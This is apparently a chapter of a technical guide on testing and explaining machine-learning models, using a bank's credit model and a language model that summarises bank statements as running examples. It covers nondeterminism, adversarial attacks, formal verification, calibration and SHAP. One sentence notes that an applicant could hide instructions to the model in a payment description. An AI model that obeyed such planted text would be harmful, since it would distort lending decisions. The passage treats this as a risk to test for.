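Developers often justify compression by showing that accuracy stayed the same. But suppose that the original and the compressed model each get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. Each is wrong on 100. If they are wrong on the same 100, they agree on everything. If their errors don't overlap at all, they disagree on 200 cases. In general,

$$\text{disagreements} = e_1 + e_2 - 2\,e_{12}$$

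where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the numbers of errors that each version makes and $e_{12}$ is the number of cases that both get wrong. If the errors were unrelated, the two versions would share about 10 of them and disagree on 180.

For the bank, 200 disagreements would mean that one applicant in five gets a different decision because of a change intended to save memory. The new errors could also fall mostly on one group. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants are freelancers, the compressed model could be wrong about every one of them and still be 90% accurate overall. So the bank should run both versions on the same applicants and count the decisions that change, in each direction and for each group. The same count works for a retrained model or a new version from a vendor. (Compression also means validating the model again.)

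### Temperature and seeds

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Many systems also have a *top-p* setting. At a top-p of 0.95, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

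At temperatures above zero, the software draws tokens with a random-number generator. The developer can fix the generator's starting point, the *seed*, to repeat the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* points out that the seed controls only this source of variation and has no effect on rounding.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The order in which numbers are added depends on the batch, so rounding can change a language model's answer even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*) measured this effect in four language models at temperature zero. The twelve set-ups combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models ran in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and one 32-bit format. Near the number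 1, neighbouring values are 1/128 apart in BF16, a common format for language models, and 1/1,024 apart in FP16. The gaps in the 32-bit format are thousands of times smaller.

The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
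| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models. Their long answers give them more chances to diverge, and their two most likely next tokens often have almost equal probabilities. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one set-up, while in another "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points. The length of the first model's answers varied by about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5.

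AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of nine points is about three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point in BF16 and by 0.12 points in 32-bit precision. Averages over many questions are therefore fairly stable even when single answers are not. This doesn't help the bank much, because each applicant gets one summary.

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for single runs at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise running the model several times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars. Their software saves memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for the calculations.

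A second remedy is to keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that software may split one long sum into pieces, add them in parallel and combine the results, to keep all parts of a graphics processor busy. Whether and how it splits the sum depends on the size of the batch, so the order of addition can change with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the processor itself does not cause the variation. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lab adds that servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem, because their load varies too.

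The lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers (matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation) so that they always add in the same order, which makes them *batch-invariant*. In a test summarised in UNC Charlotte lecture slides, the lab sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With the new operations, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new operations are slower. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one job took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, had adopted the method. LLM-42 proposes an alternative in which the software generates tokens and then verifies them.

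Batch-invariant operations fix the order for one set-up, but a new type of processor or a new version of the software can still change it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the probabilities of all the tokens, so it may also affect results at temperatures above zero, when the software samples from them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* warns that regression tests, which check that an update has broken nothing, can fail even when nobody has changed the model if they assume that each prompt has one answer.

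A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the model leaves a missed payment out of Keller's summary, it will do so every time it runs on batch-invariant software. But because the bank can reproduce the mistake, it is easier to investigate.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models are *mixtures of experts*. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a *router* that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest for that token. A model can thus have hundreds of billions of parameters but use only a fraction of them for any one token, so its total parameter count overstates the computation behind each answer.

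The router can also turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. Suppose it picks the top two experts, and the second and third have scores of 0.312 and 0.311. If a rounding error reverses their order, the token goes through a different expert and the layer's output changes abruptly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists such routing among the sources of variation and notes that it can depend on the server's load as well as on tiny numerical changes. Load matters directly in systems that limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch, because other people's requests can fill an expert that would have processed part of Keller's summary.

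In Thinking Machines Lab's test, Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave 1,000 identical answers once the arithmetic was batch-invariant. Routing therefore doesn't prevent repeatability as long as the routing scores are identical and no expert drops tokens.

### Settings to fix and record

The bank can control nearly every setting of the credit model. It should compare the unrounded estimate with the 20% limit. An estimate of 20.04% would then lead to a refusal but appear on an officer's screen as 20.0%, so the refusal would look like a mistake. The bank has much less control over the language model if a vendor runs it, because the vendor chooses the batch size and may change the hardware or the precision. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different providers. The bank should ask for the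 contract to state the settings, and it should store every summary that an officer used, since it may be unable to generate the same summary again.

| Setting | Credit model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Units and parameters; other sizes tried; error on training loans and on later loans | Exact model and version; total parameters and parameters used per token; results of attacks on each size considered |
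| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit numbers; no rounding before the comparison with 20% | Format of the weights and of the arithmetic |
| Compression | None | Method, number of bits, calibration data; decisions or answers changed, by group |
| Sampling | None, since the model gives one estimate | Temperature, top-p, seed, maximum length of answer, number of runs |
| Batching and hardware | Software version | Whether operations are batch-invariant; type and number of processors; version of the serving software; any limit on tokens per expert |
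| Record of each case | Inputs, unrounded estimate, model version | Full prompt, full answer, date, provider |

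## Measuring and certifying robustness and reliability

Once the bank has finalized its network and settings, it can test the claims it wrote down, such as "a one-point typing error changes at most 1 decision in 100". A failure is easy to interpret because anyone can reproduce it. If a test finds no failures, either the model is robust or the test was too easy.

### Changed inputs and new populations

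Developers test how well a system handles accidental damage to its inputs by damaging some on purpose. ImageNet-C, a common set of test photographs, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each. If the bank adds the one-point error to 10,000 past applications and 60 decisions change, the rate of changed decisions is 0.6%, with a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points, so the claim holds for this kind of error. The test does not cover larger errors, such as a clerk typing 4% instead of 40%.

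Tests on corrupted inputs overstate robustness when the developer has trained on the same corruptions. A network trained on blurred images may do well on blur and badly on fog, so the developer should reserve some types of corruption for testing.

Text is harder to alter without changing its meaning. The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that detects false reports. The provider picks equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with random Spanish words, and checks whether the classification changes. This test is easy to run, but a random replacement can delete a "not" or make the description of a theft meaningless, in which case a changed classification may be correct. So someone should read a sample of the altered reports.

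To test for distribution shift, the bank needs real data from another time or population. It can train the model on older loans and test it on newer ones, or leave all freelancers out of training and test on them. Each test covers only one shift, so good results on freelancers are weak evidence that the model will work in a recession.

The bank should also report results by group. Suppose the network makes errors on 80 of 1,000 test applicants, including 12 of the 50 freelancers. The overall error rate is 8%, but the rate for freelancers is 24%. Because the test includes only 50 freelancers, their true error rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many freelancers.

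Two networks can score equally well on the usual test and still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally accurate models the training will produce. They retrained models, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Copies of an image classifier were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more on corrupted ones. Copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease differed on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

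Lee, Yao and Finn later used such disagreement to choose between classifiers. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), they trained several classifiers to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new setting. They then used a few extra labels to decide which classifier to keep.

A simpler check is for the bank to train ten networks with different seeds and run all ten on the freelancers' applications. If six approve an applicant and four reject them, the result depends on the seed, and a loan officer should review the application. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten networks learned from the same loans and may share a mistake.

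### Attacks

With white-box access, an attack program searches for altered inputs that the model misclassifies. It calculates how the model's error responds to each input value, moves the values slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Accuracy under attack is the share of test cases that the model still classifies correctly after the search. This accuracy is an upper limit on the model's real robustness, because a better search might find misclassifications that this one missed.

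A weak attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is. Valentim and colleagues' network resisted a one-step attack about half the time but a twenty-step attack almost never. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Three use the model's gradients, which measure how its error or scores change with each input value. The fourth changes random squares of the image and uses only the model's outputs.

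The fourth attack is included because some defences hide the gradients without making the model robust. Suppose a network rounds every brightness value to one of ten levels before it classifies the image. A tiny change to a value usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change may still cross a rounding boundary and alter the answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They defeated six of these completely and one partly.

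Two simple checks can reveal a flawed robustness evaluation. Accuracy should fall to zero when an attack can change the image without limit, and an attack that uses only the model's outputs should not succeed more often than one that uses its weights. Even a model that passes both checks and withstands AutoAttack should still be tested with an *adaptive attack*, designed for that particular defence.

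The bank's problem is much smaller because time in the job is a whole number of years, so the bank can try every value from 0 to 40 for every refused applicant. If none of these values produces a loan, the bank has proved that lying about this one fact would not help those applicants.

### Proofs

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region breaks a rule. It starts with the range of each input value and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer.

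Suppose a scaled input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the network adds up two units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. The true maximum of the sum is 1, because the two units are never positive together. But a verifier that knows only that each unit lies between 0 and 1 can conclude only that the sum lies between 0 and 2, so it can't prove that the output stays below 1.5. If it splits the input range at zero, the second unit is zero for positive $x$ and the first is zero for negative $x$, so it can show that the output is at most 1 in both cases. This splitting is called *branch and bound*. The best tools also replace plain ranges with straight-line bounds, which track how units move together, so they need fewer splits.

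Without good bounds, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Each unit is either on or off, so the four units in the bank's network have at most 16 combinations, while 20 units can have over a million.

A yearly competition shows how far the tools have come. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the rule in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers made it in two months with an AI coding tool.) These are some of the winner's results:

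| Task | Parameters in each network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
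| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the problems for the large VGG16 network allow only one pixel to change, which keeps the ranges narrow. The vision transformers are tiny, but the benchmark's designers removed the images that a simple method could already verify or an attack could break (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

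In the sentence problems, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing their numbers, and asked for proof that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right class. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the problems, even though the classifiers had gone through adversarial training on such boxes. Many points in a box correspond to no real sentence, so some of these failures may never occur in use. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

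Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such case. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 proofs, while the next best tool reported 123. Kaulen and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools because it contains few known counterexamples. ACT also had ten faulty results on other tasks, so its 200 proofs need an independent check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can verify.

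Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the finished model rounds every number. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers handled results very close to the boundary. The organisers ran each counterexample in one fixed software version. If it violated the required property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they accepted it but did not count it against another tool's proof. The bank can avoid most of this problem by proving slightly more than it needs, for example that the log-odds stay at least 0.001 below the refusal limit.

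#### Certified accuracy on images

Accuracy measured under attack is much higher than accuracy that has been proved. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255, which is among the best published results. For changes of the same size, Ladner and colleagues list a state-of-the-art certified network with 35.5% certified accuracy and 57.2% ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, the figures are 66.0% and 83.5%. Part of the gap arises because researchers choose networks that verifiers can handle, and these are less accurate even without attacks. Better attacks might also lower the 74%, though nobody knows by how much.

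Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier may run. For changes of 2/255, a wider version of the network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for the narrower version. But with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases turned out to be safe, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so the test can't show which is more robust.

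Readers also have to check how a certificate measures distance. Hu and colleagues certified 73.2% of the same images, but only for Euclidean changes of up to 36/255, or 0.14. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 is a Euclidean change of 1.74, about twelve times as large.

For the bank's three inputs, a verifier can check wide ranges of values as well as small regions around past applicants. The competition's new specification language can express rules that compare two runs of the same network, so the bank could ask for a proof that another missed payment never lowers the estimate, for any debt ratio from 0 to 100% and any job length up to 50 years. An ordinary neural network needs this proof because it lacks the monotonic constraint that can guarantee the property in boosted trees.

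### Certificates from random noise

A certificate based on a margin and a Lipschitz constant works best with specially built layers, and verifiers scale poorly to large networks. *Randomised smoothing* works with any classifier that the developer can run many times. The software adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this with fresh noise, and returns the most common class.

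Suppose class A would win a share $p$ of all possible votes, with $p$ above one half, and the input then moves by a distance $r$, taking its cloud of noisy copies with it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that the move does the most harm when all the points that vote against A lie beyond a flat boundary on the side the cloud is moving towards.

Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For A to have a share $p$, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input. After the move it is closer by $r$, and A's share is

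$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half as long as the expression in brackets is positive, so A keeps its majority for every move shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019, and also proved that no larger one follows from $p$ alone.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample. Suppose all $n$ votes go to A and the developer accepts an error rate of 0.001. If $p$ were below $0.001^{1/n}$, a unanimous result would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the developer can use this threshold as the lower limit. With 100 noisy copies, the limit is 0.933 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.933)$ is about 1.50, which gives a certified radius of 0.75 when $\sigma = 0.5$. With 1,000 copies, the limit rises to 0.9931 and the radius to 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous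 votes, the radius is 1.91. Ten dissenting votes in 1,000 would cut the radius from 1.23 to about 0.99.

Developers misuse the method in several ways. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a developer who certifies the vote and then deploys the network without noise has certified a different system. Choosing the winning class and estimating $p$ from the same votes makes the limit too optimistic, so the software should pick the class from a small first sample and estimate $p$ from a new one. The error rate also applies to each certificate, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be false on average.

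A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger radius, but the added noise hides detail and lowers accuracy. Without training on noisy images, the network would classify them poorly. Running a model 1,000 times for one answer may also be too slow. The bank does not need this method, because a verifier can check its small network exactly.

### Probabilities and prediction sets

A robust model can still give bad probabilities. To measure calibration, developers sort predictions into bins by the model's stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. The result is the *expected calibration error*:

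$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose two bins hold equal numbers of cases. The first has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The second has an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.62, a gap of 0.02. The expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, or 0.06.

The calibration error depends on how the bins are chosen. If the developer merges these two bins, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy 0.71, so the error drops to 0.04 although the model is the same. Overconfidence in one bin has cancelled underconfidence in the other. The same can happen within a single bin, for example between freelancers and employees. Very small bins raise the error, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A low error also doesn't make a model useful. If 12%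 of borrowers default, a model that assigns everyone a 12% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish borrowers who will default from those who won't.

The bank predicts each borrower's probability of default. If it estimates 15% for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 128 to 172 defaults would be consistent with good calibration. The bank can't run this check on refused applicants, so it has almost no evidence about its estimates above 20%.

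*Conformal prediction* turns a model's outputs into sets of possible outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. The developer sets aside calibration cases that the model didn't train on and scores the model's error on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome. For 90% coverage with 999 calibration cases, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because $(999 + 1) \times 0.9 = 900$. For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

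If the new case is like the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model, which can be a formula or a network, but a bad model produces larger sets.

The condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the cases arrived must carry no information. A recession or a new website that attracts freelancers breaks it. Fitting the model on the calibration cases also breaks it, because their scores will then be too low. Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases, the coverage in use will usually lie between 88% and 92%.

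Coverage is also an average over people. Suppose again that 12% of borrowers default. If every set includes "repays", the sets are already correct for the 88% who repay, so they can reach 90% coverage while missing ten of every twelve defaulters. The bank should calculate a separate threshold for defaulters, which guarantees 90% coverage among them, although more sets will then contain both outcomes and be no help in deciding whether to lend.

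### Failures too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they happen once in a thousand cases, such as a bank-statement summary that gives an applicant somebody else's debts. Suppose the bank tests its language model on 3,000 statements and finds no such errors. If the true failure rate is $r$ and the trials are independent, the chance of finding none is $(1-r)^{3000}$. This falls below 5% when $r$ is above about 0.1%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. When a test finds no failures, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If the bank had found one failure, the limit would be about 0.16%.

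To show in this way that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, the bank would need three million trials without a failure. Proofs are therefore attractive for systems such as aircraft controls.

The trials are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. If the bank tests 30 statements 100 times each without a failure, it has 3,000 successful runs but only 30 statements, so the share of statements that cause failures could still be almost 10%. The test cases must also resemble the cases the system handles in use. The limit does not cover an applicant who hides instructions to the model in a payment description, because he chooses the text to influence the model's output.

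### Repeated prompts and paraphrases

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so a single run per question is a poor measure of reliability. A stricter measure is the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed. A model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs. Benchmarks often report the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds, which for this model is nearly 100%. That score suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but not a loan officer who gets a single summary and can't tell whether it is correct.

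To estimate the strict score from $n$ runs with $c$ successes, a developer counts how many groups of $k$ runs contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs and $k = 2$, both runs succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, or 62%. The developer should calculate this share for each task and then average the results, because a model that always solves half the tasks is much more consistent than one that solves every task half the time.

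Developers commonly test paraphrases by comparing average accuracy on the original and reworded questions, but the averages can be equal even when the model gets different questions wrong, as can also happen after compression. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each of five wordings. The share it gets right in all five is 90% if its errors always fall on the same questions, but only about 59% if the errors are independent. The bank should therefore report this share as well as the averages.

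Some apparent sensitivity to wording is only variation between runs. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time. A disagreement rate of 35% between two wordings would be almost no evidence that wording matters. The developer has to run each wording several times and compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between runs of the same wording.

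Summaries need one more step, since two good summaries rarely use the same words. The bank can extract the key facts from each summary, such as the number of missed payments and total monthly debts, and compare them with the statement. A person should also read some of the paraphrases, because software that rewrites "no payments missed since March" can easily change its meaning.

### ISO/IEC 24029 and the Spanish guide

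The international standards sort these tests by method. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for neural networks, with field trials and benchmarking among the empirical ones. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. According to a summary in a standards catalogue, these formal methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A provider should count an inconclusive result as uncertified, as researchers do when a verifier runs out of time. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026. Its introduction recommends using statistical methods alongside formal ones because statistical methods can explore a wider range of conditions.

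AESIA's guide is more practical. It came out of a Spanish trial programme for twelve high-risk systems and is not legally binding. It recommends that providers set robustness goals and metrics, plan and run experiments, analyse and interpret the results, and make a decision based on them. It also recommends validating and running the system in identical software environments, and checking whether changes in numerical precision affect the results.

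AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both local robustness, around particular inputs, and global robustness, which it defines as a guarantee for all valid inputs. The bank can do this for its formula and its small network. Verifying global robustness is unrealistic for a language model, given that the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP have only about 4,000 parameters. According to the guide, no suitable formal method exists even for its own example of a staff-promotion system, so the example uses statistical and empirical tests instead.

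Under the guide, a provider whose results are not good enough changes the goals, the metrics, the experiments or the system, and repeats the process until the system reaches its goal. This is sensible engineering, but it is risky to treat the final pass as evidence, because an inadequate model can pass by luck. If such a model has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. The bank should keep one set of loans out of all these rounds, fix the pass mark in advance, and use that set only once.

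## Explaining a model's predictions

Nobody can read the bank's network, so the bank needs a separate method to explain the network's results. Keller wants to know why the bank refused her and what would change the decision, while a validator wants to know how the network treats debts in general. The bank can use each method below to answer only one kind of question, and several need a setting that the bank has to choose and defend.

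### How the model behaves overall

*Partial dependence* shows how the average estimate changes with one fact. To draw the curve for debts, the bank takes 1,000 past applications, sets the debt ratio to 10% in all of them, leaves the other facts alone, runs the model and averages the estimates. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The height of the curve at a debt ratio $z$ is

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z,\, o_i)$$

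where $f$ is the model, $n$ the number of applications and $o_i$ the other facts about applicant $i$.

The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose ten more years in a job lower the estimate from 15% to 5% for people with no missed payments, but raise it from 25% to 35% for people with several. If the groups are equally large, the curve is at 20% at both ends, and time in the job seems not to matter. *Individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves use the same calculations but show one line per applicant instead of the average, so the two groups would be easy to see.

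Both methods also run the model on implausible applicants. When the bank sets everyone's debts to zero, for example, some applicants have no debt but five missed payments. *Accumulated local effects* avoid most of this. The software takes only applicants whose debts are near 30% of income and measures how the model's estimates for them change between 29% and 31%. It does the same at every other level and adds up the changes.

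All these curves depend on the data as well as the model. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) altered a heart-disease dataset while keeping each variable's distribution almost the same. One variable's partial dependence curve for the same model lost its clear trend. A validator should therefore check which data produced a curve and redraw it with other data.

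### A simple formula around one applicant

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, approximates the model near a single case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of Keller's application and runs the network on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula $g$ that minimises

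$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ is the squared difference between the formula and the network $f$, weighted by closeness $\pi$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complicated formulas. For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers. For a photograph, it replaces patches of the image with the average of nearby pixels.

The developer decides what counts as close. Suppose the network's estimate rises steeply until debts reach 45% of income and then stays flat. A formula fitted to copies with debts between 38% and 42% of income would show a strong effect of debts, while one fitted to copies between 20% and 90% would show a much weaker effect. The copies are also generated randomly, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME.

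LIME has a further problem in explaining why a bank refused credit. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng et al., 2022) points out that a refused applicant may be very different from anyone the bank would accept. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's predictions for applicants similar to her, so the formula may be wrong about the accepted applicants she wants to be compared with.

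### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model's estimate about an applicant, the players are the facts about her, and the payoff is the difference between her estimate and the average estimate for a *reference group* of other applicants.

Suppose a network uses only an applicant's debt ratio and missed payments, and estimates Keller's risk of default at 0.40 after her second missed payment. The reference group is all past applicants, whose average estimate is 0.12. To find the estimate when only Keller's debt ratio is known, the software combines it with each past applicant's missed payments, runs the network on each combination and averages the results. This gives 0.20. When only her missed payments are known, the same method gives 0.24.

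The contribution of each fact depends on which one the software reveals first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Debts add | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Missed payments first | 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 | 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The two shares add up to 0.28, the difference between 0.40 and 0.12, and missed payments have the larger share. On their own, the two facts add 0.08 and 0.12. The remaining 0.08 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. This equal split is a convention, so nobody can check it against Keller's finances.

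For $M$ facts, the share of fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of facts that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of facts in it, and $v(S)$ is the average estimate when only those facts are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$. With three facts, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the case where neither of the other facts is known, 1/6 to each case where one is known, and 1/3 to the case where both are.

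Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only this division satisfies:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole difference.
- *Symmetry*: facts that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- *Dummy*: a fact that never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the bank averages two models, the shares are averages too.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning. The paper derives Shapley's formula from slightly different conditions. One of these, *consistency*, requires that a fact's share not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

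If the software fills in unknown facts independently of the known ones, each share in a linear formula is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The bank had already calculated Shapley values in log-odds when it compared Keller with all applicants for an American refusal letter: 1.28 for missed payments, 0.5 for debts and 0.1 for time in the job. Nair and colleagues also prefer log-odds, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. The bank should record which scale it used, since averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give different results. For example, the average of log-odds of 0 and 4 is 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

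#### Filling in the unknown facts

The axioms determine the shares only after somebody has defined $v(S)$. Merrick and Taly show why this matters with an invented model that recommends job applicants to a moving company. The model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift. Of the applicants, 10% are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 50% are men who do. A man who lifts well scores 1, compared with an average of 0.9.

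SHAP as originally defined fills in unknown facts from applicants who share the known ones. All the good lifters are men, so knowing that this applicant lifts well raises his expected score to 1. SHAP therefore attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, even though the model never used his lifting. If the software instead fills in unknown facts regardless of the known ones, it attributes 0.10 to his sex and zero to his lifting.

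A lender in the United States should use the second version, because the reasons in a refusal letter must relate to factors the system scored. However, that version can create impossible applicants, such as someone whose card balance doesn't match her credit limit and the percentage of it she uses. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats such linked facts as one block and replaces them together, but the block's share doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

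#### The cost

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of known and unknown facts. Six blocks require 64 runs for each person in the reference group, or 3,200 for a group of 50. Thirty separate facts require more than a billion runs per person. Software therefore samples some of the orders or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model, such as boosted trees.

Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* is a version of LIME whose weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps $k$ of the applicant's $M$ facts gets the weight

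$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With ten facts, a copy that keeps one has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Copies that keep very few or nearly all of the facts get the most weight because they show the effect of a single fact most directly. In practice the software runs only a sample of the copies, so the result is an estimate.

### Choosing the reference group

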